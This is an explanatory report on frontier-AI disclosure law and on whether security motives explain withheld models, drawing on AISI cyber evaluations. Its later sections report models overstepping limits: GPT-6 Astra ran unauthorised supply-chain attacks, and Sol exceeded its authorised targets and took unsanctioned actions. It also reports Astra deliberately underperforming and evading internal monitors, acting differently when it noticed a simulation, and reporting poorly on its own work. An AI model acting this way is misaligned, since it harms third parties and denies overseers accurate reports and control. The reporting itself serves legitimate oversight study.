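New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law, including its computing and revenue thresholds, reports at deployment, ban on misleading statements and grounds for redaction (General Business Law, section 1421).

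Section 1422 sets stricter reporting rules. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one did, even if its investigation is unfinished. If lives are in imminent danger, it must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) points out that this alert does not replace the 72-hour report.

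Large developers must also send summaries of risk from internal use to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The department's guidance makes them due 30 days after each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company needs DIGIT's agreement to use another schedule, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable one by notifying the state. DIGIT may also pass the summaries to other government bodies.

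The incident reports and summaries are meant to stay confidential. S. 8828 exempts risk assessments filed under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but it could give someone an argument for requesting the assessments.

Every large developer must also file a "disclosure statement" under section 1428. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact people, and does not cover unreleased models. A developer that fails to file it can be fined $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

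Hochul also opened a state research centre in November to test AI systems independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* noted that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine an internal model. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire outside verifiers each year. The verifiers would see the unredacted documents and check whether the redactions were justified and whether the company's public statements matched what they found. Illinois has already passed a law that includes independent audits, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

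### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk (Article 51), a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

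Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk or learning that it will, which may be before the model is launched or even fully trained. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but protects trade secrets. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and to publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 78 requires the authorities to keep confidential information secret.

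A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Its safety and security chapter sets out who gets what:

- The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework within five business days of its adoption (Measure 1.4).
- It receives a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires (Measure 7.7). A company acting in good faith can get up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report.
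- It receives a first report on a serious incident within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm (Measure 9.3).
- The public receives summaries of the framework and model reports, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards (Measure 10.2).

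The EU AI Act's disclosure rules are weakest for models used only inside the company. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, which helps interpret the Act, indicates that a model used only for internal processes is exempt unless those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect people's rights. A model that only proves theorems for the research department would probably be exempt. The rules are less clear for a model that writes most of the code for a company's products, because the developer could call this research while the Commission could reasonably call it essential to the product.

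### Employees who speak up

California protects some employees who report dangers, but not if they go to the press. Under section 1107.1 of its Labor Code, a frontier developer may not prevent or punish certain reports by staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The reports must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can report violations under the state's general whistleblower law.

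Large developers must also give these safety staff an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee proves that reporting a danger contributed to retaliation against them, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

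None of this covers the employees who told Mills they considered their companies' internal models unsafe. Section 1107.1 would have protected the safety staff among them if they had taken the same concerns to the Attorney General.

New York's act has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. Article 15 of that directive protects people who go public, but only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

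### What a listed company owes investors

US securities law doesn't generally require companies to confirm or deny rumours. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids false statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by leaving out something important, in connection with securities trading.

The leading case is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an American manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold before the announcement sued. The Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. In a footnote, the court added that silence isn't misleading unless there is a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally amounts to silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it confirmed that investors can't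 sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission.

The same test can apply to an unreleased model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will never be able to sell its next model, and that this would reduce the company's value by 5%. The expected loss is 0.5% of the company's value. For a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, that is $10 billion. Courts don't apply a fixed percentage, but few investors would consider an expected loss of that size trivial.

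Nasdaq's rules require more than *Basic* does. Listing Rule 5250(b)(1) requires companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. Nasdaq's guidance on the rule, IM-5250-1, adds that if rumours or unusual trading suggest news has leaked, "a clear public announcement may be required". It may also be appropriate to deny a false rumour that is moving the share price. During trading hours, the company must notify Nasdaq at least ten minutes before releasing the news, so the exchange can decide whether to halt trading.

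Anthropic could therefore answer a vague rumour with "no comment", but might have to say more if a detailed leak moved its share price sharply. Other companies' shares fell after the March leak, when Anthropic was still private. A similar leak today would probably lower Anthropic's shares too. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. This exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules about boards, but not from Nasdaq's disclosure rules.

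Several other duties affect how Anthropic handles news of a model:

- **Employees' shares.** Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Anyone who knows a material secret about a model must not trade on it, so the company has to disclose the secret or keep those people from selling.
- **Selective disclosure.** Regulation FD forbids a company to give material news only to analysts or to shareholders likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also got early access to Mythos, so Anthropic needs such agreements with them.
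- **Theft.** If Anthropic decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, it normally has four business days to report it publicly on Form 8-K. The theft of a leading model's weights could qualify even if nobody was hurt. The US Attorney General can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

A share offering also limits what a developer can say publicly. Section 5 of the Securities Act restricts offers of shares outside the official prospectus, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include statements that stir up interest in the company. Rule 169 allows ordinary factual announcements for customers to continue, but enthusiastic hints about a secret model would be risky. Before Google went public in 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders, and Google added the text to its prospectus to limit the legal risk.

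Some caution continues after trading begins, because dealers generally have to give buyers a prospectus for 25 days. For Anthropic this period ends in mid-December, but Amodei still announced the training delay on 30 November.

Some of Amodei's statements carry more legal risk than others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident of their safety. Courts often consider such general promises too vague to mislead investors. But his later denial that an incident had caused the training delay is a factual claim, and if it were false, it could expose the company to liability under Rule 10b-5 and possibly under SB 53.

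While OpenAI remains private, it doesn't have to follow Nasdaq's rules, Regulation FD or the four-day deadline. It could ignore a rumour even if the whole industry was discussing it. But Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so OpenAI must not mislead investors in a funding round or employees who sell their shares. In 2018 the SEC used the antifraud rules against Theranos, a private company that had exaggerated what its blood tests could do. If OpenAI prepares a public offering, the limits on publicity will apply before its shares start trading.

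### What the companies promise to publish

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly promise information at launch or at regular intervals, not when a model crosses a threshold.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, **OpenAI** promised to publish, with each major deployment, the scope of its tests, the results for each type of risk and the reasons for its decision. For models above the High threshold, it also promised information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI's August warning about Astra went further than this promise because it came before the rollout.

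Anthropic committed in its February 2026 policy to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with redactions where necessary. In some cases, outside reviewers get a version with few or no redactions. These reports can cover risks that a launch document would miss, but a model that staff start using just after a report comes out may go unmentioned for months. The policy does not cover cyberattacks, but a separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 does.

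**Google DeepMind** made a vaguer promise in its September 2025 framework. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities. It sets no deadline and does not promise to tell the public. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's public debut in March 2025, calling the early version experimental. SB 53 now requires developers to publish such a report by the time they deploy a covered model.

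SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and those that don't can face a penalty. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but, according to the group, had not added safeguards its framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

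Enforcing published promises makes them more valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### A hypothetical leak

Suppose that on 8 December 2026 a newspaper reports that a large American developer has an internal model that crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. Two unnamed employees say the model can attack well-protected systems without human help. The story is true. Only staff have used the model, its training took more than 10^26 operations, and it has not escaped or harmed anyone.

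| Recipient | What the developer must tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Nothing about this model, unless the company's own framework promises it | – |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally | With the next regular submission, usually within three months |
| New York's DIGIT | The same kind of summary | Quarterly, once the law is in force |
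| European Commission | That the model exceeds the EU's computing threshold, if the company plans to sell it there | Within two weeks of knowing; probably before the leak |
| US federal government | Nothing under the June executive order, whose review is voluntary | – |
| Investors, if the company is listed | Material information, possibly including a public response to the leak | Promptly |

The developer may withhold the model's name, scores, release date and the flaws it has found. It may also refuse to say whether the newspaper is right. If it answers, it could truthfully say that it is testing an internal model and will not discuss the results. It could not safely claim that none of its models has reached the threshold, because that would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. "We have no plans to release such a model" might be true but still misleading if the company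 used it to suggest that the model did not exist.

The developer also has to follow its own framework. If the developer were OpenAI, its Preparedness Framework would require it to halt work after a Critical finding. The public might not hear about the halt, but ignoring the requirement could violate SB 53. An employee on the safety team who knew that work was continuing would be legally protected if they told California's Attorney General.

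The developer could have to disclose more if there had also been a safety incident or a theft. If the model had deceived its monitors outside a test for such behaviour and this materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have until 23 December to report it to California, assuming it discovered the incident on the day of the story. If it discovered the incident on 8 January instead, New York's 72-hour deadline would expire on 11 January. If thieves had taken the weights without hurting anyone, neither state would require an incident report. A listed company might still have to tell investors within four business days of judging the theft material, and the EU code would require a report within five days if the AI Act covered the model.

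If the developer gave the model to ten security companies the following week so they could protect their own systems, California would treat this as deployment. The developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time those companies got access, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It could redact details that would help attackers, but would have to explain what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as security allowed.

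## Can outsiders tell whether security is the real reason for a delay?

Developers may keep most facts about an unreleased model confidential, so outsiders usually have to judge a security explanation indirectly. They can ask whether another explanation fits events better and look at independent tests of the model.

### The rival explanations

A company that is short of computing power, or loses money on each request, has a reason other than security to keep a model from the public. It would probably ration the model by price or volume, open it up as capacity grew, and care little what customers did with it. Mythos fits this explanation in part. In a leaked draft reported by The Decoder, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve". But Anthropic then limited its partners to cybersecurity work and gave them free credits, which a company trying to ration scarce capacity would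 be unlikely to do. GPT-5.6 fits the explanation poorly. OpenAI went from about 20 companies to general sale in 13 days, which is too short a time to build new capacity, though long enough to move some from other work.

If a model was delayed because it wasn't ready, the developer would keep changing it during the delay, and early users would find faults unrelated to security. Anthropic did keep working on Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had received a stronger version by May, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. However, partners were already using the earlier version to find thousands of flaws. Unreadiness is a much better explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI admitted that the model reported poorly on its own work. Customers would consider that a defect in an agent, so the same fault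 may make the model both unsafe and unfinished.

A developer looking for publicity would loudly announce that it was holding a model back and make frightening claims that nobody could check. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6.1, confirming its decision to hold the model back only when a newspaper had the story. The suspicion that publicity was the motive is much stronger for Mythos, which Anthropic launched with a named project, famous partners and a warning about national security.

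Competition normally pushes companies to launch early, but it can also favor a limited preview, which lets a company claim the lead before it can serve the public and keeps rivals from studying the model. The timing in April fits the motive of claiming the lead, as OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The motive of keeping rivals away fits less well, because Google, which makes competing models but also owns a large stake in Anthropic, was one of Anthropic's first partners.

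In March The Decoder predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would time their strongest models to suit their planned share offerings. This is hard to test because an offering could explain almost any timing. A launch beforehand would bring in revenue, a powerful unreleased model would raise investors' hopes, and a delay announced afterwards would keep bad news from the first buyers. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It would be most useful to know when the company decided on the delay. If it decided before the listing, first-day buyers lacked information the company had.

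Government pressure leaves the clearest signs: a request from officials, their interest in the customer list, and a launch soon after they are satisfied. All three were present with GPT-5.6. With Astra, OpenAI decided first and then informed the White House. Government pressure and security also partly overlap as explanations, since officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability.

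### The dispute over Mythos

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made the best-known accusation of marketing on *Core Memory*, a podcast by the journalist Ashlee Vance. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (22 April 2026) quotes him calling the restriction "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

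Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* described Altman as unconvinced by Anthropic's claims, but in the words Shopifreaks quotes, he criticizes how Anthropic sold the model and doesn't deny that it could do what the company claimed. The $100 million in his joke matches the usage credits Anthropic had promised its partners, but Anthropic was providing that sum, not receiving it. He had more of a point about the period after the credits ran out, when, as The Decoder noted, partners would have to pay for the model.

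OpenAI soon restricted a model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Çelebi (2026), in *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*, reported that on 30 April Altman promised it to "critical cyber defenders" within days. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.4-Cyber two weeks earlier. These restrictions contradict Altman's criticism only in part, since anyone could buy the ordinary GPT-5.5, and OpenAI planned to give the cyber version to more organisations than the roughly 50 that had Mythos. But Çelebi noted that OpenAI had published no benchmarks comparing GPT-5.5-Cyber with Mythos, so outsiders then had less evidence for OpenAI's restriction than for the Mythos restriction Altman had mocked.

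Altman has given dramatic warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings are marketing, the charge applies to him too, but that doesn't show he was wrong about Anthropic.

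Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by The Decoder, gave a better answer. He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was warranted in this case. Anthropic could have enjoyed the attention and still been right about the danger, so the attention proves little either way. The dispute depends more on whether the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

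### How security and commercial reasons can both be true

Suppose a company releases a model if *R* − *C* − *H* is above zero, where *R* is the revenue from a general release, *C* is the cost of serving customers and *H* is the harm it expects from misuse, all in the same units.

If *R* = 100, *C* = 80 and *H* = 50, the result is −30 and the company holds the model back. If the model were harmless, the result would be +20 and the company would release it. It would also release an equally dangerous model that cost half as much to run, because the result would be +10. Neither the danger nor the cost is therefore enough alone to explain the decision, and a company that mentions only the danger is telling the truth but leaving out the cost. If *H* were 150, the danger alone would be enough, since the result would be negative even if serving customers cost nothing.

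Outsiders see the same decision whether security or price is holding a model back. They learn more when only one of them changes. Anthropic both improved its safeguards and cut its prices by 60% before it launched Fable 5 in June, so that launch doesn't show which obstacle had mattered more in April.

When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched in June, they were the same underlying model at the same price, but only the version without the cyber safeguards stayed restricted. Security can explain that difference, while serving cost can't. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's security reason was more than a cover for high costs, at least by June. It doesn't show how much the expense contributed to the decision in April.

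Safeguards can also require a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, said the company was monitoring all of the model's tool use for customers at "significant compute cost". A developer short of computing power could therefore truthfully say that it cannot release a model safely yet, because it lacks the capacity to monitor the model.

How long a restriction lasts can also help show the reason for it. A security restriction should loosen once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, while a company that wanted exclusivity for its own sake could keep it in place. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anthropic opened its restricted programme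 to applications from security teams on 6 October. The timing fits a security reason, but a company that wanted more customers might have done the same.

### What the British tests found

AISI has published the most detailed independent tests of these models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt by a model could use up to 100 million tokens.

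| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | – |

The April version was the first model to finish. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

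With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes and from 31% to 83% for six, so these counts alone don't prove that the newer version was better. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that network before, so a real improvement is likely.

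AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The simulated network in its tests had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, this time without planting a route for the attacker. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had expected no public model to complete it in 2026. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 completed attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4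 hours and cost $168 per attempt.

These results have limits too, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and no security team was watching. A badly configured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do even better with larger budgets or better tools.

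Outside evaluators agree that Astra was a large advance on Sol, but they might not all put it above OpenAI's Critical threshold. AISI said its December results supported a Critical rating, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that criminal use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to hardened targets, and OpenAI's own experts had directed Astra at a browser and an operating system. The disagreement may come from testing different targets or from defining "hardened" differently.

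### AISI's findings on unauthorised behaviour

Before Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. The tests ran in a simulation with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others use) against targets outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI made the limits clearer. AISI warned that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

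By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket complained that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI included them in the system card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

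The two results are compatible, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. But they show how much depends on who designs the test. Outsiders found unauthorised behaviour, which was one of OpenAI's stated worries, and this makes its explanation for the August delay more credible. The finding also makes the September release harder to defend on the model's behaviour alone. OpenAI was relying on filters and monitoring to stop any bad behaviour that might remain.

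Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links OpenAI's suspension of GPT-6.1 Astra to a concern that filters may not be enough to restrain future models. OpenAI said it suspended the model because of its conduct, so the article adds little evidence about the company's reason.

### Why a test score cannot establish motive

If Mythos Preview had scored no better than Opus 4.6 on hacking tests, it would have been hard to believe that Anthropic withheld it because of a leap in hacking ability. But a high score doesn't confirm that explanation, because the model would have scored the same if Anthropic had withheld it to save computing power.

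Companies have also made opposite decisions about models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the April version of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale with safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. A company's decision also depends on how far it trusts its safeguards and what it would gain from a launch, which AISI's tests of hacking ability did not measure.

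### Five things that make the claim checkable

Outsiders can't read a company's mind, but a company can make its claim easier to test.

- If it names a threshold, outsiders can see whether it applies the same standard to its next model.
- If it publishes test results, they can judge whether the danger is new or already common.
- A condition for release shows when the reason has ended, so the company can't quietly extend the delay for another one.
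- An outside evaluator with access can contradict the company's own tests, as AISI did.
- If the delay costs the company something, a false explanation is less attractive. This only works if the company would have gained by releasing the model.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named threshold | No; Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction | No; OpenAI rated it below Critical | Yes, Critical | No; only an unpublished "bar" |
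| Test results | Yes | Partly at the preview | None on 7 August; yes from 1 September | None |
| Condition for release | Better safeguards, with no published test for them | None precise; wider access within "weeks" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, with no figure | Meeting the bar |
| Outside evaluator with access | Yes; AISI published figures | US government testers, without published results; AISI after release | Yes; AISI and Irregular published findings | None named |
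| Cost to the company | Lost general sales and up to $100 million in credits | 13 days of wider sales | Paused work and extra monitoring | A cancelled launch |

The security explanation is best supported for Astra, but only if evidence from September and later counts. On 7 August, outsiders had only the name of a threshold and a partial pause to go on. OpenAI's later evidence made the August explanation more believable. That evidence is useful for judging the company's record, but it came too late for anyone deciding in August whether to believe the explanation.

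Outsiders could check Mythos Preview's capability much better than the condition for its release. The delay's cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explained that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements rather than special training. Anthropic therefore gave up selling a model that was also better at ordinary work, which would normally be a large sacrifice. But if each customer was very expensive to serve, the lost profit may have been much smaller than the lost sales.

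The gaps for GPT-5.6 have a different cause. OpenAI can't easily publish a government condition for release, and the officials involved didn't publish one either. The confirmed request is better evidence about that delay than any test score would be.

The evidence is weakest for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and admitted an embarrassing fault, so it is unlikely to have made up the reason entirely. But a company loses little by withholding a product that doesn't work properly, so outsiders can't tell from the cancelled launch whether OpenAI was acting on safety concerns or doing ordinary quality control.

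### Can developers publish more without helping attackers?

When pressed for evidence, developers usually reply that details can help attackers, which is true of some details. Anthropic was right in April to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, and it would also be dangerous to publish a working jailbreak or a list of what a monitor fails to detect. Even a description of how a tool works may be enough for somebody to rebuild it. AISI tested whether coding agents could recreate biological AI tools from limited published information.

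The reply is much weaker for the five checks, because a company can name a threshold, an evaluator or a condition for release without telling anyone how to attack a system. Rivals and criminals can learn somewhat more from an overall score, which shows what is possible. But once a company has announced that its model is too dangerous to release, they already know most of that.

OpenAI has published more sensitive facts than these. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI disclosed that when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. An attacker might find this weakness in a safeguard more useful than a score. OpenAI evidently thought the public's interest in knowing outweighed the risk.

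Some evidence has to stay secret, but an evaluator can examine it in private and publish only a conclusion. This works only if the evaluator is free to disagree with the developer in public. The US government's testers examined GPT-5.6 during the preview, but the public never saw their results, so outsiders gained little from the tests.

Outside testing also carries a risk. Later in July, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off and a live internet connection. OpenAI says the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. This is a good reason to limit such access to evaluators with secure systems, and AISI has since strengthened its own.

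OpenAI could still have supported its explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra by publishing how often the model exceeded its authorisation, without describing how it did so. It had already done this for GPT-5.6 Sol and the original Astra.
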